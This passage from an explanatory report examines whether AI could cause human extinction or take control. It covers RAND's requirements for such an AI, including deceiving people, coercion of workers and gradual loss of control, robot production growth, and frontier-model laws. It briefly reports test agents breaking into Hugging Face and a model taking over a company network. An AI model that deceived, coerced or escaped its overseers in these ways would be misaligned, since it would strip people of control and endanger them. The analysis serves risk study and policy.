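|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't reach everyone, and some people would survive the nuclear winter |
| Engineered diseases | Possible; the researchers couldn't say how likely | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Gases that heat the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping it |

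Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill more than 99.99996% of eight billion people to leave fewer than 3,000 survivors.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
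- access to key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't detect it

Two of these requirements concern the physical world. In the disease scenario, the AI needs human helpers or generally capable robots, and it needs to keep running after most of its maintainers have died so that it can find the survivors. The researchers thought the infrastructure that AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down before the AI found them.

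The AI's survival seems less essential in the third scenario, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet after the last data centre had stopped. The report also acknowledges that a catastrophe could leave so few people, in such poor conditions, that the next natural disaster would kill them. This leaves a gap in the argument that AI depends on people, since someone who wanted everyone dead and didn't care whether the AI survived might accept either outcome.

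Vermeer thinks a developer could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people would give up its benefits to prevent a highly uncertain disaster. He instead favors reducing nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent gases, improving pandemic monitoring and researching AI safety. These measures would help against both human and machine attackers.

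#### An AI that can wait

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied that RAND had started from the wrong problem, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The group argues that an AI already in control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

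This reply implies that an AI already in control would not need to meet all four of RAND's requirements at once, as an AI attacking a world that can fight back would. It could meet them one by one, and could order people to build their own robot replacements. But the comparison with Rotterdam leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent, most likely people who obeyed it. The reply shows that control could make extinction much easier, but does not explain how an AI would gain control.

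*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought extinction was still 10 to 20 years away. He thought people might irrecoverably lose control sooner, within one to five years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on them.

### Needing people without obeying them

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps opinions about AI risk, includes a hopeful version of the argument from dependence. On this view, superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself, so even a very powerful AI will need people, and if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop running while some humans survived. Even if all of that is true, it doesn't guarantee that people will stay in charge while AI still needs them.

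An AI could survive causing human extinction only if it could run without any human labour, but to stay in control it would only need enough people to keep doing their jobs. It could pay, threaten or persuade them. Often it wouldn't have to do anything, because the grid that supplies a data centre also supplies hospitals and homes, so workers who cut the power to stop an AI would also cut off their own families.

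AI Impacts thinks it would be hard for an AI to coerce people into keeping it running, because the people with the necessary skills live all over the world and have different loyalties. This is a good objection to a secret plot, but a weaker one if the AI already manages the companies where those people work, since they would be cooperating with it by doing their jobs.

Being needed gives people some protection. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were best for growth. An AI that relied on skilled workers would have similar reasons to keep them healthy and perhaps fairly content. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, expects a superintelligence to have no need to get rid of humanity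 because people are so useful. However, an AI could keep people alive because they are useful without giving them any say.

In the extreme case Lee imagines, an AI makes all the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doesn't think people would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't. The AI wouldn't need to be much cleverer than its workers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could outnumber people and, if they worked together, would have the advantage.

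Lee's workers would know who was giving the orders, but control could also pass to AI so gradually that nobody resists. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon have modelled this possibility, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). People may also come to depend more on the machines. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) that after an attack by hijacked robots, trained repair workers might be scarce because robots had taken over much of their work. A society in that position would lose a lot by switching its AI off, even if the AI still couldn't survive alone.

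### How many people AI needs

AIs' dependence on people is a matter of degree, and Cotra would like someone to measure it by estimating how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that tens of millions of people are currently needed to sustain the AI population. She thinks the number needed matters a great deal for judging takeover scenarios, especially once it falls to thousands or hundreds.

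The table compares three workforce sizes and is based on wages of $50,000 a year per worker. The last column uses a 0.1% chance per year that any given worker exposes a secret scheme, independently of the others.

| People needed | Share of the world's population | Yearly wages | Chance that nobody exposes the scheme in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | $50 billion | Practically zero |
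| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | $500 million | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 1 in 27 million | $15 million | 74% |

An AI that needed a million human workers to keep running would have to rule more or less openly, with the cooperation of governments or very large companies, because a band of fanatics would be too small. An attempt to kill everyone else would probably fail, since the workers would need food, medicine and spare parts from many more people. The AI's dependence on people would therefore still be a strong protection against extinction, but it would help against loss of control only if the workers, or the governments above them, were willing to stop work together.

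Ten thousand people could all work for one company or live under one government. A large business could afford their wages, and a dictator could force that many people to work. Outsiders might then have no peaceful way to stop the machines, since none of the necessary workers would answer to them. On these assumptions, the AI still couldn't operate in secret, but it wouldn't need to if a state protected it.

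If an AI needed only a few hundred people to keep running, they could be committed supporters or prisoners held at one site. The AI might keep them alive on stored food for years while robots learned the remaining jobs. Its dependence on people would then protect hardly anyone beyond those few hundred.

Lee thinks that until robots can do everything, an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. He is unsure of the figure. If a machine in a Chilean mine does 99% of the work, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Other people have to climb telephone poles or drag cables through crawl spaces. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

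Lee's point about geography suggests that a single total can mislead. If only two hundred engineers can repair a certain lithography machine, they have more power over an AI than a million people who load boxes, because almost anyone could replace a loader by following instructions through an earpiece. The protection comes from the steps where replacements are scarce, and it disappears when AI masters those steps, even if millions of people still work elsewhere in the chain.

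### Mapping the work that still needs hands

Cotra wants researchers to map the whole process of producing and running AI, and record which steps people do and which robots do. They could start by measuring how automated TSMC and the power stations are now, then repeat the measurement over time. For each step, a useful map would give the number of people, how long a newcomer would take to learn the job, and how long the step could stop before data centres began to fail. Losing a power station would matter within minutes, while a quartz mine might close for a year before anyone ran short of chips.

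Cotra would count any step on such a map that machines take over, whether the machine is a humanoid or an arm bolted to the floor. Lee would watch humanoids in particular, because he expects specialised machines to leave the last 1 to 5% of a job to a person. Rapid automation with few humanoids would therefore suggest to him that people remain essential.

Planned Obsolescence offers a way to score each part of the map by how far output would fall if all the people left. In every major industry so far, it would fall by 100%. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point where that figure first drops below 100%. Parity comes when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Adequacy across all of AI production would roughly mean self-sufficient AI. Parity measures something closer to bargaining power, because it compares how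 much output depends on each side.

When AI first becomes able to keep running without people, probably nobody will notice, because no company would hand its factory to machines that could barely run it. Trials could give earlier warning. For example, a data centre or chip factory could send everyone home for a week, then a month, and publish what broke. But AI Impacts calls it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself. Smaller trials carry some of the same risk, because every failure that engineers find and fix makes the machines less dependent on people.

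## How fast robots could multiply

Even if AI could do all the thinking that people do at work, including controlling a robot's hands, there would still be far too few robots to do people's physical work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while billions of people do physical work. A company can copy software in minutes, but it has to build every robot out of metal, motors and electronics.

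The length of the shortage would depend on how fast machines could make more machines. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. The usual measure of its speed is the doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots or industrial output to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, which takes ten years if the doubling time is one year and sixty years if it is six.

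### From coached workers to tiny machines

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect this growth to come in three stages. In the first, while robots are still scarce, AI directs human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones, and good coaching could close much of that gap. AI could also run ordinary firms as well as the best firms, and people who lost office jobs could move into manual work. They estimate these three gains at about 2x, 3x and 2x, or 12x combined, which they round to 10x.

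Doubling the number of manual workers looks like the weakest part of the tenfold estimate. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce wouldn't double even if every office worker joined it. Subsistence farmers could move to factories, but tractors would first have to replace them. The extra workers would also need machines and materials. Tenfold is therefore probably too high, and the gain would happen only once in any case.

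Growth starts to compound in the second stage, when robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. The mines, furnaces, parts makers and power stations reproduce as a system, so no single robot has to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build other things. Small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can take in material faster. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how short doubling times could become. But nobody knows whether anything that multiplies so fast could build something like a power station, which flies can't do. Energy might also limit the speed of doubling. Today's solar panels take about a year to return the energy used to make them, so factories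 that ran on them couldn't double faster than that. Duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, doubles in days, so better technology could in principle relax this limit.

Robots could also get easier to make as factories gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years.

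### Two rough estimates of the doubling time

That example starts from a doubling time of one year, which Davidson and Hadshar reach tentatively from two directions. One starts with existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.67 trillion of value, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). It did so with $5.46 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. If all that new value went into more factories, manufacturers would need about two years to make as much capital as they already have. New factories could help to build the next ones, though, so continuous reinvestment is faster:

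doubling time = 0.69 × capital / yearly output = 0.69 × 5.46 / 2.67 ≈ 1.4 years

(The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears whenever something grows continuously.)

Most factories don't run all night, but factories staffed by robots could. In a separate calculation described below, running around the clock speeds up growth by about 40%, which would cut the doubling time from 1.4 years to one. Other corrections lengthen it. Some output has to replace worn-out equipment, and much of manufacturing makes things like food and medicines, which aren't used to build anything. Companies that make machinery owned only 6% of manufacturing's capital in 2022, so they would have to expand enormously before manufacturing as a whole could double at this speed.

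The other estimate starts from a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, its work covers its price in five months. The number of robots would also double in that time if robots needed nothing except other robots, but each one needs a building to work in, tools, electricity and steel. If each robot needed another $140,000 of equipment, its work would take a year to cover the combined cost. A robot's work would also become less valuable as robots became more common, because the $240,000 is based on what people charge for their labour now.

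Both estimates are therefore close to a year, but only after fairly loose adjustments. They are good enough to make a month or a decade look unlikely under full automation with present-day machinery.

### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

In August 2026, Binder published a more careful answer. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

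Binder combined these tables with a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

A simple example is an economy whose only product is a machine that can build copies of itself. Each year, after repairs, the machines produce new machines worth half their own value. If the owners add all the new machines to the stock at the end of each year, 100 machines become 150, then 225, and the stock doubles in about 1.7 years. If they keep half and sell the rest for other uses, 100 become 125, then 156, and doubling takes 3.1 years.

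With hundreds of goods, every industry has to get enough of everything it needs at the same time:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the part of that output that production uses up, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium. Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment. Bx is the stock of buildings and equipment needed to produce x, so gBx is the new equipment required if everything grows at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which the two sides balance with nothing left over for consumption.

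In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), the technical version of his argument, Binder finds that an economy growing at that rate would devote 17% of its output to machinery, up from about 1% today, and almost 20% to construction, up from 5%. The table shows how long such an economy would take to double, with each row adding a complication to the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time if machines keep present hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
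|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| A large share of output going to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. In his August essay, Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. He thinks rival companies and countries would reinvest more, since any that didn't would soon fall behind.

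Robots are a small part of the problem, accounting for 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, while data centres account for 0.5%. A robot can therefore repay its price in weeks while the economy around it takes a year to double. Binder's essay seems to play down the effect of a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips slightly too much. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if machines run for as many hours as they do now. But even robots that cost $300,000 each wouldn't prevent fast growth, provided they worked.

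### The slow first years

These speeds assume an economy already organized to make machines. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and converting it would take time. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* calculates the fastest transition that keeps consumption at or above its present level. It uses the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, as a stand-in for the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

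If machines ran for the same hours as they do now, that output would first double after 4.3 years. The second doubling would take another 1.9 years and the third 1.5. If plants ran day and night, the first doubling would take 2.4 years. Half a year of building delays and reinvesting half of output would lengthen that to 4.3 years.

The number of robots would rise much faster, because it starts near zero. In the round-the-clock version, it passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

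A simpler calculation in the same work suggests that total output could double for the first time even if most investors held back. Investors put about 13% of American GDP into physical capital. If all of that went into a fully automated sector that reinvested everything it made, total output would double in about five years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, output would still double in about twelve years. A sector that doubles every year or so makes up for a small start fairly quickly, so cautious investors could delay the growth by years rather than generations.

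### What the calculation takes for granted

Everything so far assumes that machines can do every job needed to make more machines. Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Amdahl's law, which earlier gave the limit on how much AI could speed up research, uses the same arithmetic. On Binder's timetable without building delays, output would reach that 20-fold limit in roughly six to nine years. He expects that someone would have automated the last tasks by then too.

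The example is simpler than a real economy because it assumes that all the freed workers can learn the remaining task and move to where it has to be done. If only half of them could, the ceiling would be about tenfold. If people still had to do one task in five, it would be fivefold even with perfect retraining. Jones and Tonetti include a similar limit in an economic model with what they call weak links, where every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. The hope that somebody would automate the last tasks in time is a forecast about new technology, which the rest of Binder's calculation carefully avoids.

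#### Old technology and better technology

Binder assumes that engineers have already developed AI workers and robots that do the job at a reasonable price, and then holds technology fixed. The first assumption makes growth look too fast if robots at that point still wear out quickly or need very expensive hands, because somebody would have to solve those problems first.

But in other ways, assuming fixed technology makes his estimate too slow. Companies designed today's factories around people. A mine now needs offices, canteens and lorries with driver's cabs, but an automated mine would not. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* removes such costs and lets each industry use older methods where they need less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 needs many more workers than a modern one but less capital per ton of steel, so it is a good choice when robot labor is cheap. Changes like these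 cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is less sure of some of them, such as how far builders could replace durable equipment with cheap equipment that wears out sooner.

#### Diminishing returns

Economists have a more general objection. In the simplest growth model, output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles the output and growth continues at the same pace. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that if α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in. It calls the condition that α is exactly 1 a knife edge, and argues that earlier forecasts of explosive growth, including one by Davidson, depend on it.

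The objection is right about the long run, but growth can take a long time to slow. In this model, the growth rate is proportional to K^(α−1), so it halves after capital has grown tenfold if α is 0.7, but only after capital has grown a thousandfold if α is 0.9. The size of α therefore matters much more over the first decade than whether it is exactly 1.

Natural resources are the most likely cause of diminishing returns once labour is no longer scarce. Mining is only about 1% of output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* estimates that poorer ores would barely slow growth over the first few doublings. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen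 it to about 1.4. The solar figure is too optimistic, because four hours of storage is nowhere near enough for reliable solar power, as one reader objected and Binder agreed.

#### Chips and gearboxes

Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, since it would be hard to double their production every year with present technology. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the capital required, and that companies could make up for long waits by expanding the industry further in advance. The reader doubted that money could scale up such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder conceded that one of his broader industry categories might contain a hidden chip bottleneck. He also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, he says, chips could slow growth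 considerably until AI became more efficient.

Denain and Rivière looked for shortages among robot parts instead. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are in the shortest supply. If robot makers took the world's whole output of reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as they built in 2025. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

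Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become very useful at the end of 2027 and demand surges. They think factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million looks plausible. They assume ordinary human managers and workers, without help from the new robots. Wartime production supports the idea that industry can speed up. American fighter plane output was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War mobilisation, and nearly tripled each year during it. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government funding.

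#### Permits

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder assumes that advanced AI removes all regulatory delays. That is a very large assumption about governments. The same work gives a formula that shows what happens without it:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here a is the growth rate with no waiting, τ is the wait in years between paying for new equipment and using it, and g is the growth rate that results. If a is 0.79, Binder's figure for plants that run day and night, the doubling times are:

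| Wait before new equipment produces anything | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years |
| Six months | 1.2 years |
| Two years | 1.9 years |
| Five years | 2.9 years |

This simple version applies the same wait to machines and buildings, so it exaggerates the effect of slow planning offices. Even so, with a five-year wait, the economy still doubles every three years, far faster than any large country grows now. Slow permits only delay growth, while refusing permits altogether could stop it in one place. Binder expects production to move to wherever the rules allow it.

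#### Somebody to buy the output

Another reader asked who would want all these goods, or "who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for more than three doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose, such as an arms race. People who kept control of the machines might also decide they had enough.

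### How fast robots spread now

Vasco Grilo, who reposted the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely one is. Existing robots give some idea of what can slow their spread in practice.

Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots took six years to double the last time. Denain and Rivière find that the pace of production varies greatly between kinds of robot:

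| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, while production of useful, established robots is growing slowly. The Chinese forecast of more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026 implies that humanoid growth has sped up. But Denain and Rivière caution that this growth may not last, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Some manufacturers can already build far more robots than they sell, so the current shortage is of robots worth buying. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics had a factory able to build over 10,000 robots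 a year but expected to ship only hundreds in 2025.

Robots could multiply faster if their prices fell. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs typically fall 20% each time production doubles, based on solar panels and other industries. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000. But even cheap robots would sell only if they did work that people would pay for.

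#### Waymo

Driverless taxis are the best example of a robot that does a whole job for paying customers. Waymo started in 2009. It gave only 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 but reached 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Over that period, its weekly rides doubled in under seven months on average. On November 4, 2026, it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to Sacra.

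Growth since March is harder to judge. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) set out a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. On November 17, a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million", according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*. But the cars' weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, so the service has kept growing.

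Waymo's fleet stayed very small for fifteen years, then grew tenfold in under two. This history can support the view that robots will spread slowly or the view that they will spread fast. The fleet is still tiny, at 4,000 cars, so long after the first ones drove on public roads. But most of the delay seems to have come before the cars drove well enough, and Binder starts from a world where robots already work well. Even so, the recent growth doesn't show that an industrial explosion would be as quick, because Waymo gets its cars from an industry that already makes tens of millions a year. A small fleet can double every seven months by taking a few thousand of them, but an industrial explosion requires the car industry, and the steelworks and power stations behind it, to double as well.

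#### Starship

Starship's delivery robots, Lee's example of slow adoption, are harder for the optimists to explain, because they are much simpler than a car and already worked well in 2020. Full automation would remove the human labour that Lee suspected was holding them back, including the labour for repairs. Starship is therefore weak evidence about a world where robots maintain other robots, but better evidence about the years before that, when each robot still needs some human help and has to compete with human couriers.

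Binder argues that slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years at most, because AI workers would fit into existing jobs much as newly arrived skilled workers do. That is plausible for software, which firms can try for a month and then cancel, but less so for robots, which are large purchases that need to be installed and insured. Waymo, for example, has to enter one city at a time.

### How long the shortage would last

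None of these calculations gives a physical reason for robots to stay scarce permanently. That would happen only if some essential tasks were never automated or governments kept refusing permission. Otherwise, physical limits only delay robots, and the length of the delay varies a lot with the assumptions. The table shows how long a fourfold increase would take. The first four rows use the figures for utilities in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, and the last continues the recent trend in the number of robots.

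| Assumptions | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|
| Full automation; plants run day and night; consumption stays at today's level; no building delays | About 4 years |
| The same, but machines keep present hours | About 6 years |
| Plants run day and night; half of output reinvested; half a year of building delays | About 7 years |
| Plants run day and night; 30% of output reinvested; a year of building delays | Over 10 years |
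| Robots spread as they have lately, doubling every six years | 12 years |

To survive without people, an AI system would need enough robots to replace the people who keep it running, which Cotra guesses would take tens of millions. It wouldn't have to wait for the economy to quadruple. In Binder's round-the-clock version, the world has 20 million robots about four years after full automation becomes possible. The slower ramp-up that Denain and Rivière find plausible, with people running the factories, might reach that number a year or two later. If the number of robots instead started at the roughly 100,000 humanoids expected from China in 2026 and doubled every six years, it would take about 46 years to reach 20 million.

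The four or five years in the fast cases begin when AI can control robots well enough to do the work. If companies had already built millions of suitable robots by then, the wait would be much shorter.

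## What rules on models reach

The shortage of capable robots gives governments some time to decide what to regulate. Several have started with the core model, because few organisations make frontier models and many build products on them.

### Why lawmakers start with models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that a historical median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth as much computation as the largest training run. A regulator can watch the developers of three models far more easily than every company that connects a model to a robot, a bank account or a hospital's records.

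The data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI projected that the equipment for the largest training run would cost about $200 billion by 2030 if investment kept growing as it had, and about $30 billion even if it levelled off. Building on that scale requires ordering chips from a handful of suppliers and arranging an enormous supply of electricity.

The developer can also fix a fault in the core model once, for all the products that rely on it. Rules on developers can apply before a model is released. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a law about customers or robots would not have helped.

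Lawmakers mostly decide which models to cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model's developer has legal duties. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

Computation is only a rough guide to ability, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The first model Epoch AI identified above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models would by then cover many ordinary ones, unless it was raised.

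### Judging a model without its setting

Critics answer that harm depends on who uses a model and where, so nobody can judge a model's safety from the model alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse downstream of the model, for example in email filters, and they expect people and organisations to keep control of AI.

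The setting matters even more with robots. "Move the knife 20 centimetres forward" is a reasonable instruction when the knife is over a chopping board. Whether the movement injures someone depends on where people are standing and on the robot arm's speed and weight, and the core model's developer may not know any of these.

This is a good argument against a law that certified models as safe, but the laws passed so far mostly just require developers to look for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and report serious incidents. That information is useful in any setting. In AISI's test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected company network for $168, and a model that can do that is a concern no matter who rents it.

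The critics also assume that someone can still block the harm after a model has been used. Email companies can filter out phishing messages, but there are fewer checks to stop a skilled biologist from making a dangerous virus. The argument for regulating models is therefore strongest where a single use could be catastrophic, and weakest for everyday injuries, which depend on the machine and the room it works in.

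### The laws in December 2026

In December 2026, two of the main laws on AI models were in force and a third was about to take effect. A US federal bill was still in committee.

| Law | Status | Who it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
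| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with stricter duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
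| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in committee | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those that earn and spend more | Much the same, plus yearly audits and, for the largest, continuing outside assessment |

#### The European Union

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026) points out that these duties can matter for robots, because general-purpose models often supply a robot's perception, language or planning. The model's provider must then meet the duties, whether or not the robot itself counts as high-risk.

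The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, meaning harms on a scale that could affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The European Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in this category. The Act's preamble includes a model's capacity to control physical systems among its examples of what to consider, which gives a provider good reason to test what its model could do with a robot. But a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself, and this one sets no limit on speed, force or anything else that a provider could use to determine when its model had failed.

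In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules. The rules for AI built into machinery now take effect in August 2028, but the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and enforce on August 2, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. Europe is therefore enforcing its rules on models almost two years before its AI rules for machinery begin.

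The same reform gave the AI Office sole oversight of many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This sole oversight does not extend to a robot company that builds on another company's model.

#### California and New York

California's law covers foundation models, which the text published by Counsel Stack defines as models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many different tasks. Developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations must manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

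The incident has to happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a weapon, escaping its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The law doesn't mention robots, but the last of these would cover a core model that used machines to attack a crowd.

It would not cover most of the harm that robots are likely to do. A humanoid that falls on a child injures one person, far below the threshold of 50. Even an accident with 60 victims might not qualify, because murder and assault normally require intent or recklessness, and lawyers have yet to settle what either would mean for a machine. It is also unclear what counts as a single incident. If a faulty update led robots in 60 homes to injure one person each, a court could count one incident or 60.

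New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, focuses on severe harm and the developers of the largest models. In December 2026 it did not yet apply to anyone. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. If a fault had spread to many robots, that deadline would be short enough for other owners to be warned, but only if the incident was serious enough to report.

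#### Federal action

No federal statute overrides these state laws. Attempts to do so have so far consisted of an executive order, a White House framework and a statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026). The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In May 2026 the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

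The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. The original version would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. In November, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her version's chances there.

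The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the July version leaves states free to regulate the people and companies that use AI. A state could still decide where robots may operate, even if Congress took over the rules for model developers. Federal rules would then cover models and state rules would cover most uses of robots, a split much like the one in the dispute over models and machines.

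The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same threshold of 50 victims and the same reference to murder and assault. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. That exclusion could matter a lot for robots. If a core model directed a robot to lift a patient and the robot action model made it grip too hard, the core model's developer could blame the action model.

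The bill goes much further than the state laws in letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first suspension could last up to 45 days, and after a formal finding the Secretary could suspend the model for renewable periods of 90 days. A suspension could stop every robot that relied on the model for planning. The robots would then need a safe way to stop in the middle of a job, but the rules for model developers don't guarantee that they would have one.

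### Robots below the thresholds

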